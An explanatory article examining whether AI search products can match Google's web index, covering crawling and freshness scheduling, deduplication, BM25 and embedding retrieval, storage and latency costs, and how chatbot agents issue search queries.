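# Whether AI search engines can compete with Google's web index, and why a web-scale index is hard to build

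## What a web index is and why chatbots need one

A web index is a searchable database of web pages. A search engine builds the index in advance and picks results from it, so someone who searches Google is searching Google's copy of the web, not the live web. Google and Microsoft's Bing are general search engines, which answer queries on any subject from an index of the whole web.

Google has dominated general search for over twenty years and, according to Communications of the ACM's *Answer Engines Redefine Search*, still had about 90% of the market in 2025. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that gave people another way to find the same information. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and the answer engine Perplexity are now AI search products, which retrieve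 web pages for a question and write an answer from them. Since May 2024, Google has also shown AI Overviews, which are summaries that appear above its links. Many companies can train a strong language model, but very few own a large and fresh index of the web. A company without an index has to get its pages from someone who has one.

### A query in a general search engine

When someone types "claude shannon birth date" into Google, looking for the mathematician who founded information theory, Google has already done most of the work needed to answer.

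Google divides that work into crawling, indexing and serving. Nobody keeps a central register of all web pages, so Google has to find them. Its crawler, a program called Googlebot, copies the pages on its list and follows their links to find new ones. Site owners can also submit lists of their pages. Googlebot runs each page's code in a recent version of Chrome because many pages show little text until their scripts run. It skips pages that require a login or that owners have closed to crawlers, and it slows down when a site's server starts returning errors.

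Indexing makes the copies searchable. Google analyses the text, title and images of each page and groups pages with similar content. The web has many short biographies of Shannon, for example, and a good number are copied from one another. Google picks one representative page from each group to show. It also records each page's language, the country it concerns and how usable it is. Google stores all this in a database on thousands of computers. It leaves some pages out, often because their content is poor, but says the index still contains hundreds of billions of web pages and other items.

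When the query comes in, Google's machines retrieve the pages that match it and rank them by hundreds of factors, all in a fraction of a second. One factor is the searcher's location, so "bicycle repair shops" brings up different results in Paris and in Hong Kong. Location hardly matters for the Shannon query, which returns a list of links with an encyclopedia entry somewhere near the top.

### The same query in a chatbot

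Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, works through the same query, in which a user asks when Shannon was born. Claude first says it will search, then outputs the query "claude shannon birth date". Anthropic's servers run the search and return results, each with an address, a title, the page's content and the date it was last updated. Claude then writes a sentence giving the date and place of birth, with a citation that includes the Wikipedia article's address and up to 150 characters of the supporting passage. Finding a single fact usually takes one to three searches, while research that compares several things can take ten or more.

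The example is slightly artificial, because Claude would not normally search for Shannon's birthday. Under the same guide's rules, it answers questions about established facts from memory and searches when a request concerns news, prices, scores or anything else that may have changed, or when the user asks it to.

The query a chatbot sends to a search engine often looks little like what the person typed. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* describes a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8, a protein found on some immune cells. ChatGPT might send a search company the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", go through the results, and then send a narrower query about one drug, such as "CHS-114 conference 2025".

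Grounding means giving a language model retrieved pages or other sources so that it bases its answer on them and not only on its training. The usual technique is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The software has to open the articles itself, a step that older search engines left to the reader. Toshit Panigrahi, who runs TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI firms for access, told Communications of the ACM that Google might crawl a publisher's articles 1,000 times a day, while AI applications might open the same articles tens of thousands of times. A chatbot can open a page only if it has the address, and for most questions it gets the address from an index.

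A poor index therefore leads to poor answers. In September 2025, the federal court that heard the US government's antitrust case against Google found that the quality of search results directly affects that of a chatbot's responses, because the model treats those results as fact. OpenAI had started building its own index because of problems with the results from outside suppliers. Grounding reduces errors but does not eliminate them, and OpenAI warns users that results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or wrong.

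The court also described how Google grounds its Gemini models with a system called FastSearch, which retrieves fewer documents than Google Search and returns results faster, but at lower quality. Google's choice of speed over its best ranking is mildly encouraging for rivals, because it suggests that a chatbot can be useful with somewhat worse results than Google Search provides.

### Why a trained model does not replace an index

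The court gave several reasons why a language model needs to look things up even though it was trained on a large part of the public web. A model cannot supply a fact that was missing from its training data. It handles common information fairly well but little-known information badly, and it does not retain everything it was trained on. When it lacks a fact, it may produce a plausible falsehood, called a hallucination. These findings rest on testimony from the spring of 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, though not equally on every point.

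Models have improved least at answering questions about recent events. Every model has a knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. The court gave the example of a model with data up to October 2024, which could not answer a question about Taylor Swift's engagement in 2025. Retraining takes weeks or months, too long for a question about this morning's news. Anthropic's specification page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a cutoff of June 2026 for a model released on September 1 of that year, a gap of two to three months. *GPT-6 Astra*, a page from Amazon's cloud business AWS, lists a cutoff of April 30 and a launch on September 8 for OpenAI's model, a gap of a little over four months.

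The gap also widens for as long as a model stays in use. AWS promises to keep GPT-6 Astra available until at least September 2027, when its newest training data will be more than sixteen months old. A single cutoff date also doesn't cover every subject. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* gives a cutoff of March 2026 but cautions that the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025 in some domains.

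The court's finding needs some revision for rare facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, measuring storage and recall separately, which an ordinary quiz doesn't do. To test storage, they gave a model the article's text up to the fact and had it supply the rest, or answer a question with that text provided. To test recall, they asked four questions without the text, in two wordings and in both directions (where did this band first play, and which band first played here). The strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them directly, and still missed 11–12% when allowed to generate a chain of reasoning first.

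Models did worst on rare facts, mostly because they failed to recall facts they had stored. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages, against 99.5% for the most-visited fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it could directly recall 63.3% from the little-visited pages and 84.6% from the popular ones. Letting the model reason before answering cut that gap from about 21 points to 12.5, but took more computation. So the court was right that models do badly on obscure matters, but the best models have often stored the fact and fail to recall it when asked.

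Wikipedia is an easy test, however, because developers favour it as training data. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) drew harder material from web pages that a standard quality filter throws out. They wrote 1,094 questions on which sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on August 26 or August 27, 1910, and put them to 32 models without search. The three strongest failed outright on only 2–3% of the questions, although they gave both documented answers on only about half. A company might prefer small models because they are cheap to run, but every model with fewer than ten billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) failed outright on more than 40%.

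The large models' results are impressive, and they weaken the case for searching on every question. But the test did not cover the web's most obscure information, because Pan and colleagues kept a question only if authoritative sources such as Wikipedia also supported both answers. That would have excluded things people constantly search for, such as the opening hours of a village hall or a fault code that one mechanic explained on one forum.

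Invented facts are where the change since 2025 is greatest. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics to models that had no search tool and had instructions to answer only when confident. The best accuracy in November 2025 was 39%, which Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared. The team also measured a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + abstentions)

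The hallucination rate is the share of a model's failures to answer correctly in which it gives a wrong answer. For GPT-5 the rate was 81%, which means it answered about half of all the questions wrongly. By the autumn of 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 68% accuracy and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of 4% on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current edition of the same test. The new edition drops questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it, so the real gain in accuracy is probably larger than the two accuracy figures suggest.

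Even the top-scoring model leaves about a third of these questions without a correct answer. Abstaining is much better than guessing, but the user still needs an answer, which has to be found elsewhere. An index is more useful when a model abstains reliably, because the software can then search only when it needs to and avoid the expense otherwise. Jackson and colleagues write that small models that seldom guess may suit work with search tools, but that a model that knows too little can also search badly, for instance because it misreads an acronym in the question.

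### Why training data is not an index

A company that has trained a language model has a training corpus, which is an enormous collection of web text. A training corpus is different from a web index, although from outside it can look like most of one.

Developers filter a training corpus once, heavily, to remove spam, duplicates and pages that would teach the model little. An expert witness told the court that one corpus kept only 0.14% of the openly available data. Developers then train the model on what is left, typically in a single pass, adjusting its parameters along the way. Training doesn't require the pages' addresses, and nobody has to look up a particular page afterwards. If a page changes the next day, the corpus is still just as useful for training.

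A web index needs recent copies of pages, or the chatbot will quote last month's price. Software has to find the right few pages among billions in a fraction of a second, thousands of times over. The index also has to keep each page's address so that the chatbot can cite the page and the reader can check the answer. Pages for an index have to be filtered differently from training data, because a village hall's badly written page is worthless for training but necessary for someone who wants the opening hours.

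A language model and a search index can still be built from the same crawl. Google trains Gemini on the Google Common Corpus, which it takes from Docjoins, a store of public pages that Googlebot has visited within the last few months. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, is much smaller, with a little over 3 billion documents in its latest release, according to an internal Google document quoted by the court. A rival can train a capable model on a public archive, but it still has to build the systems that keep pages up to date and find them on demand.

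### What it would take to compete

An AI search product can credibly compete with Google's index if it passes three tests:

- Its answers are as good as those built on Google's index. This has to hold for recent events and for long-tail queries, the rare or unique ones that together make up a large share of all searches, as well as for easy questions.
- Neither Google nor Microsoft can cut off its supply of pages, whether by ending a contract, raising the price or blocking access.
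- People go on using it, and the company can bear the cost of serving them year after year.

A product can do well on one of these and badly on another. A chatbot that rents Google's results may give excellent answers until the contract ends. A small search engine with its own crawler doesn't have that risk, but may miss the only page that answers an unusual question. A rich company could build a good index of its own and still lose money on every search until its investors stop funding it.

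## Crawling: finding pages and keeping them fresh

A crawler starts from a list of pages its operator already has, called seed addresses, and follows links to find more. The German Academic Web, a research archive, started from about 150 German academic homepages. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), who work for the public archive Common Crawl, compare the two archives in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*. Common Crawl takes each month's list of addresses from the database left by its previous crawl. A new company has only its seeds, because it lacks the kind of database that a search engine has after twenty years of crawling.

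### From an address to a stored page

The crawler puts addresses it has found but not yet visited in a queue. The queue tends to grow faster than the crawler can work through it, because one page may link to a hundred others, so the order of visits matters. Common Crawl ranks websites by harmonic centrality, which adds up 1/d over all the other sites, where d is the number of links it takes to get from that site to this one. A site scores high if it is a few links away from most of the web. Common Crawl also limits how many pages it crawls from each host (one website address, such as www.example.com). Another approach is to score each address before downloading the page. *Pre-Crawl Prioritization and Seed Classification for Large-Scale Web Archiving* (2026) describes a system that combines clues in the text of the address with the reputation of its domain and the resources the visit would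 use.

Before fetching a page, a well-behaved crawler reads the site's robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers may visit which pages. It also has to limit how often it requests pages, because a large crawler could easily overwhelm a small server. The research crawler in *Coverage-Aware Web Crawling for Domain-Specific Supplier Discovery via a Web--Knowledge--Web Pipeline* (2026) waits at least 1.5 seconds between requests to the same domain and opens no more than ten connections in total. At that pace, copying an online shop with ten million pages takes about 174 days. Adding machines doesn't shorten this, because all of them together must keep to the site's limit.

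Google adjusts its crawl limit for each site. The limit sets how many connections Google opens at once and how long it waits between fetches, according to Google's *Optimize your crawl budget*, a guide for owners of large websites. It rises again while a site responds quickly. In July 2026 Google added that every site starts with the same conservative limit and that all of Google's crawlers share it, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Updates Its Crawl Budget Doc* (2026) reported. Google (2026) explained in a post on how its crawling works that Googlebot shares a crawling system with other Google products, so heavy crawling for one product can leave less capacity for another.

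Googlebot then downloads the page. It reads the first 2 megabytes of an ordinary file and the first 64 megabytes of a PDF, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Googlebot File Limit Is 15MB But 64MB For PDF* (2026). If the page has not changed since the last visit, the server can reply with a "not modified" code, and Google reuses its old copy. Otherwise Google downloads the page again. It fetches the page's scripts separately, so one page can take several requests. The crawler then adds any new links to the queue.

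The software still has to remove duplicates and spam. A common way to find duplicates is to reduce each page's text to a short fingerprint and compare the fingerprints, which is much faster than comparing the pages. According to an internal Google document quoted by the court in the US antitrust case, removing duplicates reduces the number of links from about 1 trillion to the 100 billion that Google processes for possible indexing.

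### Endless addresses and obscure pages

Many of those trillion links lead to pages that no person wrote. A website's calendar with a "next month" button can produce empty pages endlessly. A shoe shop that lets visitors filter by 10 colours, 12 sizes and 20 brands, and sort the results in 5 ways, has 12,000 addresses for what may be a few hundred shoes. Google (2017) ranked the kinds of low-value address that most hurt the crawling of a site. Filters and session identifiers, which are codes that give each visitor a different address for the same page, came first. Duplicate pages within the site came second, ahead of error pages that aren't labelled as errors, hacked pages, endless spaces such as the calendar, and spam. Crawling these pages uses up the site's limit and can seriously delay the discovery of its good pages.

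Software can generate pages without end, so a count of all the pages on the web doesn't mean much. Google calls the web "a nearly infinite space" that it cannot fully explore. A crawler therefore needs rules for when to stop, and these rules affect obscure pages the most.

Obscure pages are harder for a crawler to find than famous ones, though just as easy to download once it has their addresses. Thousands of pages link to a famous page, so the crawler would find it even if it missed most of those links. A village hall's page may have only one link, from a parish website that itself has few links and a small crawl budget. Ranking the queue by links helps avoid junk, but it puts this page near the end. A volunteer running the site could submit a sitemap, a list of its pages, but may do so only for Google, if at all. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, testified in 2025 that with less common sources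 "we may not know that they even exist".

Some evidence from Google suggests that this is where rivals' indexes fall short. Pandu Nayak, the Google vice president in charge of search quality, described a test to the court in 2023. Google took a large sample of queries, collected Bing's results and checked how many were in Google's index, then did the reverse. Google had most of Bing's results, but Bing lacked a meaningful share of Google's, and the gap was wider for long-tail queries than for popular ones. Google presented this test in its own defence and the figures stayed confidential, so it is weak evidence of the gap's size. A wider gap for long-tail queries is plausible, though, because obscure pages answer those queries.

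A crawler's owner can't simply count the pages it has missed. One way round this resembles how biologists estimate the fish in a lake, by tagging a catch and seeing how many tagged fish turn up in the next one. Paris, Paris and Baumann (2026), in *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage from Longitudinal Set Intersections*, apply the idea to repeated crawls. Suppose each crawl captures a share c of the pages within its reach, and a share α of those pages survives from one crawl to the next. The share of one crawl that reappears n crawls later is then

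overlap = c × αⁿ

and fitting this curve to the real overlaps gives both c and α.

The formula treats all pages alike, and Paris and colleagues found that it did not fit either archive. The fit improved when they assumed a permanent core, which every crawl captures, and a changing remainder. The core was about 40% of domains in Common Crawl but only about 6% of individual pages in the German Academic Web. Of the other pages in the German archive, 62% survived from one half-yearly crawl to the next, and each crawl captured about 51%. In the model, such a page lasts for about 1.6 crawls on average and is captured only about 0.8 times, so many pages disappear without ever being archived. The true losses are larger, because the method cannot count pages that no crawl could have reached, such as those with no links at all.

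A new search engine should be able to crawl the well-linked core of the web fairly quickly. The rest keeps changing and is much harder to find, and a single large crawl captures only part of it.

### How much Google crawls and how much it keeps

The court found in September 2025 that Google crawls trillions of pages, scores each one, and tries to keep worthless pages, such as spam, out of its index. Elizabeth Reid, Google's head of search, described the steps in a court filing quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* (2026). Google first crawls pages, using signals of quality and freshness as a guide. It then marks up the pages, for instance as spam or duplicates, and builds the index from the marked-up copies. The index has tiers, and Google assigns each page to one based on how often it expects to need the page and how fresh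 the page has to be. A diagram accompanying the filing showed that only a small part of what Google crawls reaches the index.

The best public figure for the size of Google's index is about 400 billion documents in 2020. It comes from a government lawyer's question to Nayak, who replied, "I don't know the specific number, but maybe," according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023). Nayak confirmed that the number of documents had fallen for a time, because pages had become longer and Google was storing more notes about each one, so fewer fit in the same space. Nayak said this did not worsen results overall, and that a bigger index is not necessarily better because "you might fill it with junk".

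The figure is six years old and nobody at Google has confirmed it, but it fits Google's statement of hundreds of billions of pages. It is harder to reconcile with the internal document, which says Google processes 100 billion pages for possible indexing. The two numbers may refer to different years, or the 100 billion may cover only one round of crawling. Either way, a rival that wants an index of Google's size needs at least 100 billion pages and perhaps several times that.

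Common Crawl is tiny by comparison. Its October 2026 archive has 2.16 billion pages, about half of one percent of 400 billion and down from 2.61 billion in October 2025. This slightly understates what Common Crawl offers, because each archive is a sample and a user can combine several. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that about 0.7 billion of that month's 2.14 billion pages were new to Common Crawl. But many pages in the older archives will have changed or disappeared since they were crawled. The August crawl also averaged only about 53 pages per host, so it is a poor substitute for an index, though its 40.2 million hosts make it a good source of seeds.

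### How often to return

The standard model of freshness assumes that a page changes at random, at an average rate of λ changes a day, and that the crawler returns every I days. The chance that the page has not changed t days after a visit is e^(−λt). Averaging this over the whole interval between visits gives the share of the time for which the stored copy is current:

share current = (1 − e^(−λI)) ÷ (λI)

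The product λI is the average number of changes between visits. For a page that changes once a week, weekly visits make λI equal to 1, and the copy is current about 63% of the time. Daily visits raise this to about 93%, and monthly visits lower it to about 23%. Going from weekly to daily crawling takes seven times as many visits and gains 30 percentage points. Going from daily to hourly takes 24 times as many visits again and gains only about 7 more.

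It seems natural to visit pages in proportion to how often they change, so that a page which changes nine times as often gets nine times the visits. Cho and Garcia-Molina (2000), in *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, proved that this is always worse than visiting every page equally often, unless all pages change at the same rate. (By "worse" they mean that a smaller share of the copies is current on average.)

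They explain why with an example of two pages, one that changes nine times a day and one that changes once, and a crawler that can make one visit a day. If the crawler visits the slow page at midday, there is an even chance that the day's change has already happened. In that case the new copy stays current for the remaining 12 hours, so the expected gain is 6 hours. Visiting the fast page instead has an expected gain of only 40 minutes, because the page soon changes again. With ten visits a day, splitting them nine to one in favour of the fast page gains 12 hours, an equal split gains 13.3, and the best split, seven to three in favour of the fast page, gains 13.7.

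When visits are scarce, the best schedule leaves out the pages that change most often. Cho and Garcia-Molina worked out the case of five pages that change one, two, three, four and five times a day, with five visits a day to share among them. The best schedule gives the first four pages 1.15, 1.36, 1.35 and 1.14 visits a day, and the fifth none.

To see how much this matters on the real web, the two researchers crawled about 720,000 pages from 270 popular sites every day from February to June 1999. About 23% of the pages changed at least daily. They then estimated what would happen to a collection of 100 million pages with an average of one visit per page per month:

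| Schedule | Share of copies current |
|---|---|
| In proportion to change | 12% |
| Equal for all pages | 57% |
| Optimal | 62% |

Proportional visiting does so badly because pages that change often take nearly all the visits and still go out of date almost immediately. The 12% figure implies that every page changes about eight times between visits, so a page that changes once a year would wait about eight years for its next visit.

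The percentages are from 1999 and would be different today, but the formula doesn't depend on them. It assumes that pages change at random times. The pages that Cho and Garcia-Molina could check fit this assumption, though they couldn't detect more than one change a day. A page updated every morning at nine doesn't fit. Visiting every page equally often comes within five points of the optimum, which is encouraging for a newcomer because it requires no knowledge of how often each page changes.

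This model treats all pages as equally important. CNN's home page changes about every 15 minutes, according to Nayak, so keeping a copy current even 63% of the time takes 96 visits a day. A crawler could instead use those visits to check 96 pages that change weekly once a day each, and keep each of them current 93% of the time. Under the model, the visits are better used on the weekly pages, but a search engine without today's news is not much use. Cho and Garcia-Molina recognized this problem and found, in a preliminary result, that a page twice as important should get more visits, but not necessarily twice as many.

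Google's schedule does take importance into account. The court found that signals of a page's quality and popularity, along with its spam score, help determine how often Google crawls it. Some of these signals come from records of what users search for and click on, which also help with ranking. A company with few users therefore has less data for deciding which pages to crawl every day.

A new crawler also lacks a history of changes. It has to estimate λ for each page from its own visits, and a crawler that visits once a month can tell only that a page has changed, not whether it changed once or thirty times. Common Crawl's crawler builds up these estimates over time and returns less and less often to pages that hardly change (Common Crawl, 2026). Website owners can list the date of each page's last change in their sitemaps, but these hints aren't always right. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm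 Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) addresses how to use such unreliable hints. It also points out a practical weakness in an efficient method from Azar and colleagues (2018), which gives every page its own fixed crawl rate. The total number of visits then varies from moment to moment, and the company has to pay for enough machines to handle the peaks.

### What the downloading takes

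Suppose a rival wants to refresh 100 billion pages a month, at 100 kilobytes each. A month of 30 days has 2,592,000 seconds, so:

100 billion pages ÷ 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 39,000 pages a second

39,000 pages a second × 100 kilobytes × 8 bits ≈ 31 gigabits a second

This would fit through a single 100-gigabit network connection, which is ordinary equipment in a large data centre. The page size is assumed, but reasonable. Pages in Common Crawl's October 2026 archive average about 190 kilobytes uncompressed, and those in the August archive about 44 kilobytes compressed, which would put the total between about 13 and 58 gigabits a second. Scripts and other files needed to display the pages would add to this. For 400 billion pages, the original estimate rises to about 123 gigabits a second.

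Common Crawl, a non-profit foundation, fetched 2.14 billion pages in two weeks in August, or about 1,800 a second. The rival would have to crawl about 22 times as fast, which is a serious engineering project but well within the means of a company that trains large language models.

A monthly refresh is too infrequent, however, because the stored copy of a page that changes weekly would be current less than a quarter of the time. Visiting all 100 billion pages daily would take about 930 gigabits a second, and most of those visits would find nothing new. A company can avoid nearly all of that traffic if it can tell which pages matter and when they change, which Google has learned over two decades. More bandwidth would not help a rival discover a page it has never found a link to. Nor would it speed up the copying of a site that allows only one request every second and a half, and some sites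 block a newcomer's crawler altogether.

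## Storing and searching billions of pages

A crawler produces a large collection of copied pages that is not yet searchable. If the text of 100 billion pages comes to a petabyte (a million gigabytes), a machine that reads 300 gigabytes a second takes nearly an hour to read it once. To answer in a fraction of a second, a search engine has to arrange the pages so that it reads only a tiny part of them for each query.

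### Finding pages by their words

An inverted index lists, for each word, the pages containing it, like the index at the back of a book. Suppose someone searches a small collection of a million pages for "boiler E119", where E119 is a fault code. "Boiler" appears on 10,000 of the pages and "E119" on only 10. To find pages with both words, the software checks which of the 10 pages on the short list are also on the long one, without searching the rest of the collection.

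The software then has to put the matching pages in order. The standard formula for scoring pages by their words is BM25, which adds up the following for each word in the query:

w × f × (k₁ + 1) ÷ (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L))

Here f is the number of times the word appears on the page, and L is the page's length divided by the average length. The weight w is higher for rarer words:

w = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) ÷ (n + 0.5))

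where N is the number of pages in the collection and n the number that contain the word. The constant k₁ sets how soon repeating a word stops adding to the score, and b sets how much long pages lose. Common values are 1.2 and 0.75. In the example, "boiler" gets a weight of 4.6 and "E119" a weight of 11.5, which gives these scores:

| Page | "boiler" | "E119" | Length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
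| Forum post about the fault | once | once | average | 16.1 |
| Shop selling boilers | 20 times | never | average | 9.6 |
| Boiler manual | once | once | 4 × average | 7.2 |

The forum post ranks first by a wide margin because one mention of a rare code counts for more than twenty mentions of a common word. The manual ranks last, even though it contains the code, because the formula gives little weight to a single mention in a long document.

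The constants have to suit the collection. In *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026) searched documents averaging more than 5,000 words and set k₁ to 25 and b to 1. This tuning raised the accuracy of the final answers by 18% over the default settings. In the boiler example, the same values would give the shop a score of 53, far ahead of the forum post.

BM25 fails when the page and the query use different words. Someone who types "heating won't start" may need a page containing "boiler fails to ignite", which shares no words with the query.

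### Finding pages by their meaning

Embeddings deal with this problem. A model called an encoder turns each passage of text into a list of several hundred numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The encoder also turns each query into a list, and the software looks for the passages whose lists are closest to it. The software often compares two lists by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the products.

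Comparing the query with every page would again take too long. At 768 numbers per embedding and 4 bytes per number, 100 billion embeddings fill about 307 terabytes, which the machine above would take 17 minutes to read. Search engines therefore use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which examines only a small part of the collection and sometimes misses the best match.

One method sorts the embeddings into groups. *ANN v3* (VanBenschoten, 2026) describes how this works at turbopuffer, a company that sells search over embeddings. The software puts about 100 similar embeddings in each group and represents the group by their average. It then groups the averages in the same way, and repeats this to build a tree. A query starts at the top and follows the branches whose averages are closest to it. On each machine, it opens about 500 of the lowest groups, or about 50,000 embeddings. The search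 misses the right page if it doesn't open that page's group. Opening more groups makes a miss less likely but takes longer.

Another method links each embedding to some of its neighbours, forming a graph, and follows the links towards the query. *DiskANN*, a system from 2019, used such a graph to search a billion embeddings on one workstation with 64 gigabytes of memory and an inexpensive solid-state drive. Searches took less than 3 milliseconds on average and found the true nearest neighbour more than 95% of the time. Each embedding described an image patch with only 128 numbers, so embeddings of a billion text passages would need much more space.

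### Combining the two and reordering the best

Embeddings have the opposite weakness to BM25. An encoder may place E119 close to E118, since both are boiler faults, although the owner of the boiler needs the right one. Many systems therefore run both searches and merge the results. The two kinds of score are on different scales, so adding them makes little sense. Reciprocal rank fusion, which *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) uses to merge BM25 with embeddings, ignores the scores and uses only each page's position in the two lists:

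combined score = 1 ÷ (60 + position by words) + 1 ÷ (60 + position by meaning)

The 60 is a customary constant that stops first place from counting too much. The method favours pages that rank fairly well on both lists. A page in fifth place on both scores 0.031, while one that comes first by words and fiftieth by meaning scores 0.025.

A slower model, called a re-ranker, can then reorder the best candidates. It processes the query and the page together, so it can assess whether the page answers that particular question, whereas an encoder processes each page before anyone asks a question. At a millisecond per page, a re-ranker can sort 1,000 candidates in a second, but 100 billion pages would take about three years.

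The number of candidates matters because a re-ranker cannot recover a page that the earlier searches missed. *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026) tested lists of 10 to 50 documents and found that longer lists generally led to better answers. But re-ranking even 1,000 results can be slow. In *A Picture of Agentic Search*, Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues (2026) re-ranked the top 1,000 BM25 results for two sets of questions but skipped the step for a third, partly for that reason.

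### Storage for 100 billion pages

A crawler might download 100 kilobytes for a page, most of it code and formatting. An index can discard most of the download and keep perhaps 10 kilobytes of text, or about 1,700 words. A single embedding represents all those words rather crudely because it blends them together, so one line about opening hours hardly affects it. An index that splits each page into ten passages can find that line, but needs ten times as many embeddings.

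| Contents | Per page | 100 billion pages |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 10 kilobytes | 1 petabyte |
| One embedding, 4 bytes a number | 3,072 bytes | 307 terabytes |
| One embedding, 1 bit a number | 96 bytes | 9.6 terabytes |
| Ten embeddings, 4 bytes a number | 30,720 bytes | 3.1 petabytes |
| Ten embeddings, 1 bit a number | 960 bytes | 96 terabytes |

The text and ten full embeddings per page come to about 4.1 petabytes, not counting the inverted index. That would fit on roughly 100 machines with 40 terabytes of solid-state storage each. VanBenschoten gives 10 to 40 terabytes as the usual range for storage-heavy machines that cloud companies rent out. A real service would keep several copies in case machines fail, and an index of 400 billion pages would need four times as much hardware. Even that would be a modest amount for a company that trains large language models.

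The one-bit version keeps only the sign of each number, 1 for positive and 0 for negative. Both 0.94 and 0.02 become 1, while −0.01 becomes 0 even though it is close to 0.02. The software can then only estimate how far apart two embeddings are. In VanBenschoten's example, a true distance of 0.75 becomes a range from 0.69 to 0.83. The software can tell that this page is closer than one with a range of 0.87 to 0.91, but not whether it is closer than one with a range of 0.51 to 0.77, because those ranges overlap.

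Turbopuffer settles such cases by checking the full embeddings, which it keeps on disk. By the vendor's own account, this is necessary for less than 1% of the embeddings it examines and does not reduce search quality. Because Turbopuffer stores both versions, compression saves memory and reading time but not disk space. A company that kept only the compressed embeddings would need far less storage, but could only estimate the order of its closest matches.

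### Waiting for the slowest machine

With the pages spread over 100 machines, a good match could be on any of them. Turbopuffer assigns embeddings to machines at random, sends every query to all of them, and merges their best results into one list. The merged list isn't complete until the last machine has replied.

Suppose each machine is slow for one query in 100, perhaps because it is busy with something else. The chance that at least one of 100 machines is slow is

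1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

so most searches are slow, although each machine is nearly always fast. To keep slow searches down to 1% overall, each machine can be slow only about once in 10,000 queries. An engine can send the same request to two copies of the data and use whichever reply comes first, which requires more hardware. It can also stop waiting and leave out the late machine's pages. That rarely matters for a popular query with plenty of good results, but it can lose the only page that answers an unusual one.

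Turbopuffer reports that 99% of searches over 100 billion embeddings finish within 200 milliseconds. Much of this speed comes from compression. VanBenschoten calculated that reading full embeddings from disk would limit each machine to about 100 queries a second. Compression raised the theoretical limit to 10,000, though the real system levelled off at around 1,000 because the processors could not keep up. Every machine takes part in every query, so adding machines to hold more pages doesn't increase the number of queries the cluster can handle per second. To serve more people, a company has to duplicate the whole cluster.

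### A search engine built in two months

In 2025 the programmer Wilson Lin built a web search engine from scratch in about two months and described it on his blog. His crawlers peaked at 50,000 pages a second, and the finished index held 280 million pages. A cluster of 200 GPUs, the chips that run AI models, computed 3 billion embeddings. The index ran on 200 processor cores with 4 terabytes of memory and 82 terabytes of solid-state storage, and a search took about half a second.

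Lin embedded sentences instead of whole pages. A sentence such as "It also works offline" means little by itself, so he used a small model to find the earlier sentences each one depended on and join them to it. This produced about 11 embeddings per page, close to the ten assumed above. He kept the embeddings in a graph like DiskANN's, but in memory and split across many machines.

One person did this, which shows that the basic methods are publicly known. The peak crawling speed of 50,000 pages a second exceeds the 39,000 needed to refresh 100 billion pages a month. But at the peak speed, fetching 280 million pages takes about an hour and a half, so the peak is weak evidence that a crawler could sustain that rate for years.

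An index of 100 billion pages would be about 360 times as large as Lin's. If Lin's design grew in proportion, it would need about 29 petabytes of storage and 1.4 petabytes of memory, so a large company would compress the embeddings and move most of the data to disk. Computing the embeddings looks well within OpenAI's reach. In *Semantics Delivery Network*, Hua and Xiao (2026) measured a speed of 392 passages a second on one A100, an older Nvidia GPU. At that rate, 1,000 A100s would take about a month to process a trillion passages. However, every page that changes would need new embeddings.

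Lin's engine is much weaker evidence of how good a large index would be. Its 280 million pages are less than 0.3% of 100 billion, so for most obscure questions the right page was probably missing. A small index also has less junk. Suppose one page in ten million looks like a good match for a query but is useless. Lin's index would contain 28 such pages, which a re-ranker could easily check. An index of 100 billion would contain 10,000, and some of their owners would be working hard to raise their ranking. The project also didn't have to keep its pages fresh for years or answer thousands of queries a second.

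### When software does the searching

Much of this design assumes that a person types a query and looks at a page of links. An increasing share of searches comes from agents, which are language models that choose their own queries and keep searching until they have an answer. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) covers 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users. When the chatbots searched, Claude sent an average of 1.8 queries per request, DeepSeek 2.6, ChatGPT 3.1 and Grok 4.6. Nearly all the queries had fewer than 10 to 15 words, but they were longer than the two to four words that people usually type. An index that serves chatbots may therefore have to handle several searches for each question.

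Agents also search quickly and repeat themselves. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14.44 million requests to a search service for researchers. About 48% of the agents' sessions stopped after one query, against 78% in older records of people's searches. When agents searched again, they did so within ten seconds 56% of the time. About a third of these follow-up queries were near-duplicates of the one before and returned mostly the same pages. People usually stop after two or three attempts, but Pezzuti and colleagues recorded a small open model making 186 searches in one run.

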